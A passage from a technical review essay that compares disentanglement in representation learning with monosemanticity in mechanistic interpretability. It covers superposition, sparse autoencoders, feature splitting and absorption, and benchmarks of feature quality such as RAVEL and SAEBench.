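This strengthens premise 2, since "type and viewpoint" covers many lists, one for each way of matching angles across types. People can agree to measure a car's angle from the front, but somebody would have to choose a starting point for objects without an obvious front.

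The ambiguity often does not appear in practice. Szabó and colleagues trained a network on about 3,000 car models, each rendered from 24 viewpoints. The network transferred viewpoints correctly from one car to another when the backgrounds were white. Most transfers were still correct when the backgrounds were photographs, but some produced the wrong viewpoint. They suspect the greater complexity of these images caused the errors.

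### Actions, environments and later tasks

Higgins and colleagues deny premise 4 when they expect an agent to find the natural decomposition by acting. For colour, the factors an agent finds depend on its controls. A dimmer multiplies red, green and blue by the same number, which changes brightness but not hue or saturation, so an agent with a dimmer would discover brightness as a factor. An agent with three lamps, one for each primary colour, could change each colour separately and would discover red, green and blue instead.

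Observation alone may sometimes be enough to choose between the two lists. Bengio and colleagues suggested that only a few factors tend to change from one real-world input to the next. When a room gets darker, all three amounts in one list fall, but only brightness changes in the other. A learner that looks for the fewest changes would choose the list with brightness. On this view, premise 3 is false for videos but true for unordered pictures.

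Schölkopf and colleagues' hypothesis that few mechanisms change between environments works in a similar way. Suppose two rooms contain the same objects but one has dimmer lamps. Only the distribution of brightness differs between the rooms, whereas the distributions of red, green and blue all differ. If the second room instead had normal lamps and a camera that recorded half as much blue, only the distribution of blue would differ, and the list of red, green and blue would be the more stable one. The environments favour one list in each case, but which one depends on what changed between them.

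A third proposal is to choose the list of factors that makes later tasks simple. For example, hue alone is enough to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones under changing light, and the blue value alone is enough to find a screen with a faulty blue channel. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some decompositions may not be useful for later tasks.

Duan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on usefulness. They trained 5,400 models and compared each with others that had the same settings but different random starting points. A model scored well if its latents matched the others' one to one, ignoring order and sign. They reasoned that disentangled models converge on the same latents, while entangled ones each mix the factors differently. The ranking uses no labels, but it worked about as well as label-based scores for choosing models and correlated with performance on a fairness task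 and a reinforcement learning task.

However, the experiment compares models, not lists of factors. Models with the same design, trained on the same pixels, may agree because they share the bias that Michlo and colleagues described. The correlation suggests that the codes such models converge on are useful, but a different list of factors might have worked better for the same tasks.

### The axes that brains use

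If brains separate certain factors, that might be a reason to treat those factors as the right ones. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, tested whether the latents of a β-VAE match single neurons. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective brain area, taken while two macaques looked at 2,100 photographs of faces.

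They trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of these faces and selected 51 that ranked highly on Duan and colleagues' measure. They then predicted each neuron's firing rate from a model's latents, using the lasso. A neuron's *alignment* is high if a single latent does most of the predicting. The main results were these:

- The β-VAEs had higher average alignment than all the rival models, including an ordinary variational autoencoder, a face-recognition network and a hand-built model of faces.
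- Their alignment was about as high as that of small groups of real neurons compared with the whole set.
- Alignment fell sharply when random mixtures of neurons replaced the single neurons.
- Across all 400 models, the measure of disentanglement and the alignment had a correlation of 0.96.

The test with mixtures is the most relevant to the choice of factors. Randomly mixing the neurons keeps much of the same information but changes the axes, so the match seems to depend on the axes of single neurons. Higgins and colleagues also reconstructed faces that the models had not seen in training, using 12 neurons matched to 12 latents. People rated these reconstructions about as highly as those from an ordinary variational autoencoder that used 27 neurons.

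The study has several limits. The β-VAEs found only some of the dimensions along which faces vary, and they explained less of the neurons' activity overall than most rival models. All the photographs showed faces from the front, in grey and under normal lighting. When 300 people chose labels for 11 latents from 17 options, an average of 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% expected by chance. The alignment score also does not measure whether one latent predicts many neurons.

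Other studies give mixed support. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, found that people could interpret most latents of a disentangled face model, and that the latents predicted human brain scans well. In *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a hierarchical variational autoencoder aligned better with neurons in MT, a visual area that responds to motion, than a flat one did. The axes a model shares with a brain therefore depend partly on the model's design.

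Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, tested whether neurons that are easier to interpret have closer counterparts in another animal. For 168 neurons from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. The relationship was clearer in artificial vision networks.

Axes can match between two systems without matching factors that people recognise as meaningful, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) stress in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They therefore tested linguistic features separately. They also randomly rotated the axes of 12 language models and measured how well single axes predicted human brain responses to sentences. The average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, so the original axes predicted the responses better than random ones.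 Other rotations matched their targets better still.

Neural evidence can show that several learners share some axes. This counts against premise 4 if the aim is to represent faces as primates do. It does not show that faces themselves vary along those axes, because a brain and a network may share the axes as a result of common biases.

### Relative to a purpose

Michlo and colleagues conclude that the true factors are "ultimately subjective". Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that differences between pixels may not reveal the factors. Other evidence can reveal them. Quessard and colleagues used transitions to find the factors of a grid world, even when its pictures did not overlap. An agent that could push the squares in XYSquares could likewise learn which cells are neighbours.

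Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim. For position and hue, the proposed tests mostly give the same list of factors, because people can move an object without repainting it, lighting can change its colour without moving it, and many tasks need only one of the two. A list whose factors mix position and hue is possible, but would suit only unusual controls or tasks. For colour, the tests give conflicting results because a dimmer and a set of three lamps lead to different lists.

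The choice of factors depends on the purpose, but it is not arbitrary. Once someone specifies the factors they want to control, whether a latent responds to only one of them is a matter of fact, and two researchers with different tastes should get the same answer. It is therefore reasonable to let the application determine the factors, as Carbonneau and colleagues do, but researchers should report a disentanglement score with its list of factors and the reason for choosing them.

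The dependence is hardest to remove for factors such as the apparent age of a face. Nobody can change the age of a real face while holding everything else fixed, and people may disagree about what "everything else" includes. In the macaque study, raters who saw the effect of a single latent sometimes disagreed about whether it changed age or hair density, or gender or hair length. Zhou and Klindt call the existence of a true sparse generating process "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". Researchers can still test which list of face factors best predicts neural responses or helps most with a task, but these tests may favor different lists.

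## How monosemanticity differs from disentanglement

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a trained neural network by studying its internal parts. They want units that each have one meaning, which they call *monosemantic*. Monosemanticity sounds like modularity, but it addresses a different problem, in which the network already exists and nobody knows in advance which properties of the input it represents, or how many.

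### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

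The usual explanation is *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a *feature* as a property of the input that a network represents by a direction in the space of its activations (the outputs of its neurons). A 100-dimensional space can hold only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons. This causes *interference*, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Interference does little harm if the features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

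*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. In the strip's mixed code (p + h, p − h), both latents respond to both factors, although there are only two factors and their directions are perpendicular. In another example, from Bricken and colleagues, a single on-off neuron helps predict the next word from four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

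### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When five equally important features were each active on 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

Features A to E each have a strength from 0 to 1, and their directions are at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The code is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. For example, A alone at full strength gives (1, 0), and B alone at full strength gives (0.31, 0.95).

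A modular code with two latents can carry at most two features, so it can't keep all five. The pentagon mixes features more than a two-latent code has to. A latent is unaffected by a feature only if its axis is perpendicular to that feature's direction, and no axis is perpendicular to more than one of the five. Each latent therefore responds to at least four features, whichever way the axes point.

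A code with five units can do better. Each unit measures how far the two-dimensional code points in its own feature's direction. For A alone, the results are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative numbers with 0, an operation called ReLU, leaves only the first unit active, at 0.69. Dividing by 0.69 restores the original strength of 1. The same steps give these results for other inputs:

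| Input | Two-dimensional code | Units A to E |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | (0.31, 0.95) | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (1.31, 0.95) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C | (0.19, 0.59) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| B at strength 0.62 | (0.19, 0.59) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When at most one feature is active, each unit responds only to its own feature, so the five-unit code is modular. (The filter understates weak features, but keeping the largest of the five measurements and setting the others to 0 would recover every strength exactly.) If the features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, at most one is active on 97.7% of inputs.

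This fails in the last two rows, where A and C together produce exactly the same code as a weaker B. No decoder, however complicated, can distinguish the two cases.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* learns them from a large collection of activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe it in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into many feature activations,

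fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ,

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights w, the directions d and the constants b to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature, weighted by a λ that the designer chooses. It includes the length of dᵢ so that the network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. In the pentagon, A and C together at full strength produce the same vector as B alone at 0.62, but the penalty is 2λ for A and C and 0.62λ for B. The penalty therefore favours B, even if A and C were the real cause.

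Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or part of a word). One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

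Bricken and colleagues stress that having more features than neurons makes their problem very different from earlier searches for sparse disentangled codes. It resembles independent component analysis with five speakers and only two microphones. The autoencoder has to infer many feature activations from fewer neuron activations, which is possible only because most of the feature activations are zero.

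### What counts as one meaning

Elhage and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single feature. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) more exactly requires the neuron's activation to match the strength of one feature, but then uses "more monosemantic" as shorthand for less superposition. By that shorthand, the strip's mixed code is fully monosemantic, although it fails the exact definition. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) instead requires a unit's activation to correspond reliably to one semantic pattern.

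All these definitions depend on what counts as one feature or concept. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. The unit is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" and polysemantic if the concepts are species. The paper therefore does not treat the terms as having fixed formal definitions.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure the monosemanticity of a sparse autoencoder's units. Two of the scores it reviews need images or texts with labelled concepts. A third uses a separate network to measure how similar the images that activate a unit are, so the result depends on which network is used. The average similarity between images was 0.52 in the network CLIP and 0.07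 in DINOv3, and scores based on CLIP were consistently higher.

Their own score needs neither labels nor a second network. It takes pairs of images that activate a unit and divides the number of units active for both images by the number active for at least one. This works well for a concept such as "bird wings", which tends to appear with beaks and feathers, but it penalises a factor that varies independently of the others. Suppose a code for the strip has an on-off unit for each of the eight positions and four hues. Any two different pictures with hue 2 share the unit for that hue and differ in position, so they share one active unit out of three. Every unit in this code therefore scores 0.33 out of 1, even though each has a clear meaning.

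A common alternative is to ask a language model to describe what activates a unit, then test whether the description predicts the unit's activity on new text. Zhang and Wang (2026) write in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the result depends on the test data, how detailed the concepts are, and which models write and judge the descriptions. They imagine a unit that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about 0.01% of tokens. A random test sample will probably mention neither, so it cannot show that the unit responds to both.

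### The goals side by side

| | Disentanglement | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| What the units should match | Factors that produced the data | Features that a trained network uses |
| How many there are | Usually no more than the code has dimensions | Many more than the network layer has dimensions |
| What one input contains | A value for every factor | A few active features |
| What each unit must do | Vary independently, or change one factor alone | Respond to one concept |

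Templeton and colleagues place dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, within the broader literature on disentanglement. The main difference they name, shown in the second row, concerns the layer under study, such as the two dimensions of the pentagon. The autoencoder has room for one unit per feature, so its output can be modular even when the layer's neurons cannot be.

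The larger number of units still causes problems for disentanglement scores. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that theories of recovery typically assume as many latents as factors. A popular score matches each factor with the latent that correlates with it most strongly and averages these correlations, so adding latents makes a good match more likely by chance. The paper's approximate formula, √(2 ln m / n), gives a score of about 0.41 for a code of m = 4,096 random units tested on n = 100 examples. Missing factors are a separate problem, since Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score stayed perfect when a code lost nine factors out of ten.

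The third row reflects different assumptions about data. The strip has a position and a hue in every image, whereas most texts have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Elhage and colleagues accept that data can have a few important variables, such as the orientation of an object, but suspect that many rare features, each unimportant individually, matter a great deal collectively. If so, superposition may be one reason disentangling is hard. They add that a variational autoencoder's Gaussian prior may encourage superposition, since a sum of many sparse variables looks roughly Gaussian.

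A factor in one approach can become several features in the other. The on-off code for the strip has separate units for the values of hue, whereas the plain code has a single latent for hue:

| Requirement | Plain code (p, h) | On-off code |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Yes | Yes |
| Compact | Yes | No |
| Independent latents | Yes | No |
| Factorised support | Yes | No |
| Linear symmetry definition, with the strip's ends joined | No | Yes |
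| One concept per unit | Only if "position" is one concept | Yes |

The on-off code fails independence because exactly one hue unit and one position unit are on at a time. With all 32 pictures equally likely, its total correlation is 2.59 bits, and only 32 of its 4,096 possible combinations occur. But it satisfies the linear symmetry definition, because a step right moves the activity from one position unit to the next, and a matrix can do this without changing the hue units.

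Monosemanticity by itself also asks less of the code as a whole. A hundred units that all respond to the Golden Gate Bridge would each be monosemantic. Zhang and Wang therefore call it a local property, and list five requirements for a useful set of features. Three correspond to the usual criteria for disentanglement:

| Zhang and Wang | Closest criterion for disentanglement |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity: one concept per unit | Modularity |
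| Non-redundancy: one unit per concept | Compactness |
| Completeness: every concept has a unit | Explicitness |
| No dead units | None |
| Few active units per input | None |

Eastwood and Williams use "completeness" for compactness, so the word refers to different requirements in the two fields. The last requirement is more about people than networks. Zhang and Wang argue that people couldn't use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term had a clear meaning.

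Because monosemanticity and disentanglement differ over what units should match, a code can meet one standard and fail the other. Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute about a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had looked for features such as "black has a piece here", but the network represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. That feature correctly describes the network, but it is entangled relative to a list of factors with piece colour and whose turn it is, because changing either factor changes it.

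Bricken and colleagues judge a set of features partly by its role in the network. They want to understand what activates each feature and how changing it affects later layers, and they want the features to account for much of what the layer does. They leave open whether networks are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. Judging features by their role in the network removes the need to choose factors that describe the world, but it does not provide a correct answer to train towards. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is only a proxy for interpretability and that they do not know how to balance its two terms.

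Elhage and colleagues also distinguish the two by their starting points. The latent space of a variational autoencoder has no special axes by default, so disentangling tries to give it some. A layer of neurons already has special axes because its activation function acts on each neuron separately. Its problem is that it has more features than axes.

### Two kinds of recovery

Zhou and Klindt's theory contains a version of each goal. They consider a network trained to predict labels from inputs, which an unknown invertible map produces from hidden variables z. The label probabilities depend on r independent weighted sums of these variables. They prove that if the network has at least r neurons, then at the optimum the part of its activity that affects the prediction is a linear function of z. With fewer than r neurons, the optimum is generally non-linear, and recovery fails.

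A linear function of z may still mix the variables in every neuron. Two sets of further assumptions remove the mixing in different ways:

| | Recovery by single neurons | Recovery by sparse decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Causal order | The label comes first, as when someone thinks of a digit and draws it | The variables come first, as when someone labels a photograph |
| Number of neurons | Equal to the number of variables, all of which matter | At least r, which may be less than the number of variables |
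| Hidden variables | Non-negative, with exponential distributions for each label | At most k are non-zero at once |
| Main further condition | Non-negative activity, kept as low as possible | Any 2k feature directions are linearly independent |
| Guarantee | Each neuron encodes one variable, up to order and positive scale | Only one sparse z fits the activity, but neurons may stay mixed |

In the first column, the neurons themselves are guaranteed to recover the variables up to order and rescaling, which is the strict form of disentanglement. In the second, neurons can be polysemantic, and the only guarantee is that someone who knows the directions can work out the variables.

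Any two of the pentagon's directions are linearly independent, but any three are dependent because they lie in a plane. The condition on directions therefore holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2, which is why A and C together could be mistaken for B.

The second guarantee covers a task that needs only r sums of the variables, so it is narrower than the superposition hypothesis may suggest. If the labels depended on all five features separately and the network had two neurons, r would be 5, and the theorem about non-linear optima would apply instead. Elhage and colleagues avoid this case by making the map into the two dimensions linear.

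A sparse autoencoder also has to learn the directions, which the guarantee assumes are known. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a method trained on the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and notably less when more were active. Both kinds of recovery assume that the data come from such hidden variables.

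### When the words become synonyms

Some recent work merges the two goals. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define disentanglement as converting polysemantic signals into monosemantic ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, uses "feature disentanglement" for methods that resolve polysemanticity, and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses a similar phrase for unfolding a layer with a sparse autoencoder.

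The shared vocabulary makes sense historically, since both fields try to separate what a representation mixes, but it makes it unclear which requirement a method has met. By Cirillo and colleagues' definition, the on-off code for the strip is disentangled, and so is a set of features with a hundred copies of one concept. A researcher who requires independent latents would reject the on-off code.

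Monosemanticity describes only what a unit responds to. Calling monosemantic features disentangled may therefore lead readers to expect that they can change one concept without disturbing the others. But in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that changing features that mostly tracked a single concept often affected several.

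## Whether sparse autoencoder features separate known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested whether changing one feature affects only one concept. They needed a known list of concepts, so they generated 382,459 English sentences from a grammar. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They controlled the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating sentences that contained both. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations.

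### Tracking one concept, moving several

Every kind of autoencoder scored high for modularity, informativeness and explicitness, and low for compactness, on Eastwood and colleagues' measures. Most features predicted only one concept, but a classifier usually needed about ten features before its accuracy levelled off. Moderate correlations had little negative effect. Autoencoders trained on the differences between pairs of sentences still matched the concepts even when two values always occurred together in training.

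The next test was to change the features. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A classifier reading the model's final layer showed how far the log-odds of every value had moved. They define *selectivity* as the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in all values of the other concepts. The averages, for training correlations of 0.1 and then 0.9, were these:

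| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.29 |
| Top-K (keeps only the K largest activations) | 0.84, 0.53 | 0.45, 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.36 |

Selectivity has no upper limit, because its denominator is zero for a feature with no side effects. Changing sentiment, for example, can disturb eight values of other concepts. A selectivity of 0.25 then means the average side effect is half as large as the intended change, and 0.84 means it is about 15% as large.

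Interactions between features do not explain the side effects. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the sum of their separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly. Effects also add exactly in the strip's mixed code (p + h, p − h), even though each latent changes both factors. Raising the first latent by 2 raises position and hue by 1 each, and raising the second by 2 raises position by 1 and lowers hue by 1. Doing both raises position by 2 and leaves hue unchanged.

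These features were mostly modular, however, and the mixed code isn't, so the code (p, h − p mod 4) is a closer parallel. Its first latent is modular but not restricted to position, since raising it alone also changes the hue. The size of the change may also cause some of the side effects, because setting a feature to five times its highest activation puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

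### What the monosemanticity scores test

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder features with the original neurons of two language models on five labelled text datasets. For each class, such as nouns, they listed the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation, then calculated how much the lists for different classes overlapped. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap fell from about 38% for neurons to 18% for features. This tests modularity, with each class treated as a separate concept.

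Fereidouni and colleagues' main score measures how far apart a unit's activations are for different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. On texts in 14 categories, Gemma's neurons averaged 0.41, the features in a dictionary of 16,000 averaged 0.62, and those in a dictionary of 65,000 averaged 0.68. But a unit that fired weakly for sport, moderately for business and strongly for science would score well, provided the three ranges did not overlap. The researchers accept this and would count such a unit as monosemantic. The score is therefore closer to a test of each unit's explicitness than to a test of modularity.

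They also tested independent control by suppressing the units linked to one class and comparing how much accuracy fell on that class and on the others. Their own method weakens a unit more when its activation is typical of the target class. With this method, features gave more precise control than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the units off completely, features did better in only 19 of 40. Switching units off should have worked well if each feature were linked to only one class, so many features were probably still linked to several.

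For images, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. In the image network CLIP, the best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in ordinary dictionaries with as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 in dictionaries 64 times larger. Some of the second increase is expected, because the best of many units tends to score higher than the best of a few. In 79% of cases, people shown two sets of images agreed with the score about which set was more focused.

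This score tests only modularity, not compactness or explicitness. Filus and Pokuciński criticised it for depending on the network that judges similarity. Their own label-free score had a correlation above 0.75 with it in 16 of 18 settings for the network DINOv3, but agreed with it less consistently for CLIP.

The same study of CLIP changed single features to insert or suppress concepts in the answers of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. This shows control, but independent control also requires other concepts to stay the same. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) report that they adjusted gender or age in image generators with little effect on other attributes. Each adjustment changed a set of features, and different features affected different aspects of gender, such as hair style. Their result therefore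 supports independent control but not compactness.

### Changing one attribute of a city

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test independent control using facts about cities and four other types of entity. Each of the 3,552 cities has six attributes, including country, continent and language. To test a feature for continent, they give the model a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the feature's value with its value for a sentence about Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia". After the same swap, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The swap uses only values that the feature takes in practice, unlike a fivefold increase.

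The final score is the average of two proportions:

- *Cause* is how often the target attribute changes to that of the second entity.
- *Isolation* is how often the other attributes stay the same.

A swap that has no effect gets 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so it scores 0.5. Replacing all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's also scores about 0.5.

Some attributes are hierarchical, as when a city's country determines its continent. If a swap changes the country of Paris to Japan, full isolation requires the model to keep Paris in Europe, although no real city is in both Japan and Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not separate two attributes completely, and they treat incomplete separation as information about how the model organises its knowledge. In their comparison on the language model Llama2-7B, the best method used labels to search for directions spread across many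 neurons.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran this test and seven others on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Their version learns which features to swap and can swap many, so it does not test compactness. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark and obtained scores of about 0.61 to 0.66 for ReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a modest improvement on the 0.5 for doing nothing.

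Karvonen and colleagues added two tests that measure independent control and compactness together. Both tests set a few features, usually 20, to zero, so a concept spread over hundreds of features would survive. One test starts with a classifier that should recognise people's professions but has learned to rely on gender. If the 20 features most relevant to gender contain all of that concept and nothing else, removing them should make the classifier better at recognising professions. The other test removes the features for one class at a time and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

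### Feature splitting

Mueller and colleagues blamed the low compactness in their experiment on *feature splitting*, in which one concept spreads over several features. This often happens as the dictionary grows. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, followed a feature for words that begin with "a" in dictionaries of different sizes. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the feature:

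| Dictionary size | Feature | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | a | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | a | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | ab | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | ap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | as | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

In the smallest dictionary, one feature was enough to find nearly all these words, but the larger one required four. Splitting therefore violates compactness. It may also violate modularity, depending on which factors are listed. The new feature has a single meaning if "begins with ab" is a factor of its own, but it responds to two factors if the first letter and the second letter are listed separately.

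*A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting by training classifiers on one feature, then two, and so on. In one example, adding a second feature greatly improved the classifier for words beginning with L but hardly helped the one for N, so only the L feature had split.

### Feature absorption

The feature for "a" in the larger dictionary also usually fails to fire on words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". This fault is called *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one in some cases. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may fail to fire on "lion".

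The penalty on active features encourages this. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by the direction (1, 0) and "lion" by (0, 1), so that the word "lion" produces the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder with a feature for each direction has to activate both, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" feature instead has the direction (1, 1), it can reconstruct the activation alone, for a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the L feature is inactive for "lion".

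Absorption breaks modularity. The general feature now means "starts with L, except lion", so replacing "lemon" with "lion" turns it off even though the first letter stays the same. Absorption also breaks compactness, because finding every L word now takes two features. The representation can still be explicit, since a linear rule that adds the two features together recovers the first letter. A person who looked only at the words that activate the general feature would not notice the problem, because all of them start with L.

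Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka autoencoders, are one remedy. Their training objective requires the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the L feature is in the first group and the "lion" feature is in a later one, the first group must reconstruct the activations without the "lion" feature, so the L feature has to fire on "lion" too. Karvonen and colleagues found that nested dictionaries did best on absorption, RAVEL and both tests that set features to zero. They did slightly worse on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which researchers had mostly used to compare autoencoders.

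In one example, feature splitting seems to come mainly from too strict a limit on how many features can be active at once. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders. Peng and colleagues found that the general feature for "a" disappeared as the dictionary grew, but returned in their largest dictionaries, which allowed more features to be active at once. When they applied the same limit to the smaller dictionaries, the feature no longer disappeared.

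### Whether the same features come back

If two training runs both recovered the true features up to order and rescaling, their features would match one to one. A mismatch shows that at least one run failed to recover them, although a match could also come from a shared bias. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction it adds both had a counterpart in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160M and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

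Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Another run may therefore not find the same feature, even when its meaning is clear.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature recurs by training 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. They compared only the directions that features add, which is a looser test. The results depended on the type of autoencoder:

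| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-K | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| Hierarchical Top-K | 0.88 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |

The features that rarely recurred mattered less. Removing them hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, and these features tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. More training reduced their share in the Top-K autoencoder, but only to about 8%.

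Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many of these features are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. In an artificial example, they placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The first 80 recurred in nearly every run, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many combinations of directions in a plane produce the same sum. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also spanned closely matching spaces.

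This reply resembles the symmetry definition, which fixes subspaces but lets the axes within them vary. But the symmetry definition gives each factor its own subspace, whereas here a single subspace contains all the unstable features. That subspace is also large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's. Its stability shows that the runs have something in common, but not that they separate the same concepts.

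Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed list, and prove that larger dictionaries then recover more of the list, starting with the most common features. One condition of the proof is that any two features sometimes occur without each other. They tested this theory on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their features. These results are consistent with a stable core of common features, but they don't show whether most features in the largest dictionaries would recur.

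For hierarchies, their theory gives a weaker guarantee. It determines which inputs activate a feature, but not the feature's direction. In the earlier example, the activation (1, 1) for "lion" equals 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but also 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1). Both pairs of features fire on the same words, but adding the second "lion" direction to another activation would reduce the signal for "starts with L". Two dictionaries can therefore be equally monosemantic but have different effects when used to change the model.

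### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is best seen as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". On this view, features need not satisfy recovery up to order and rescaling as long as they are useful. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues provide some support for this view by comparing autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For Top-K autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller amounts, and the scores for independent control did not consistently improve with more data.

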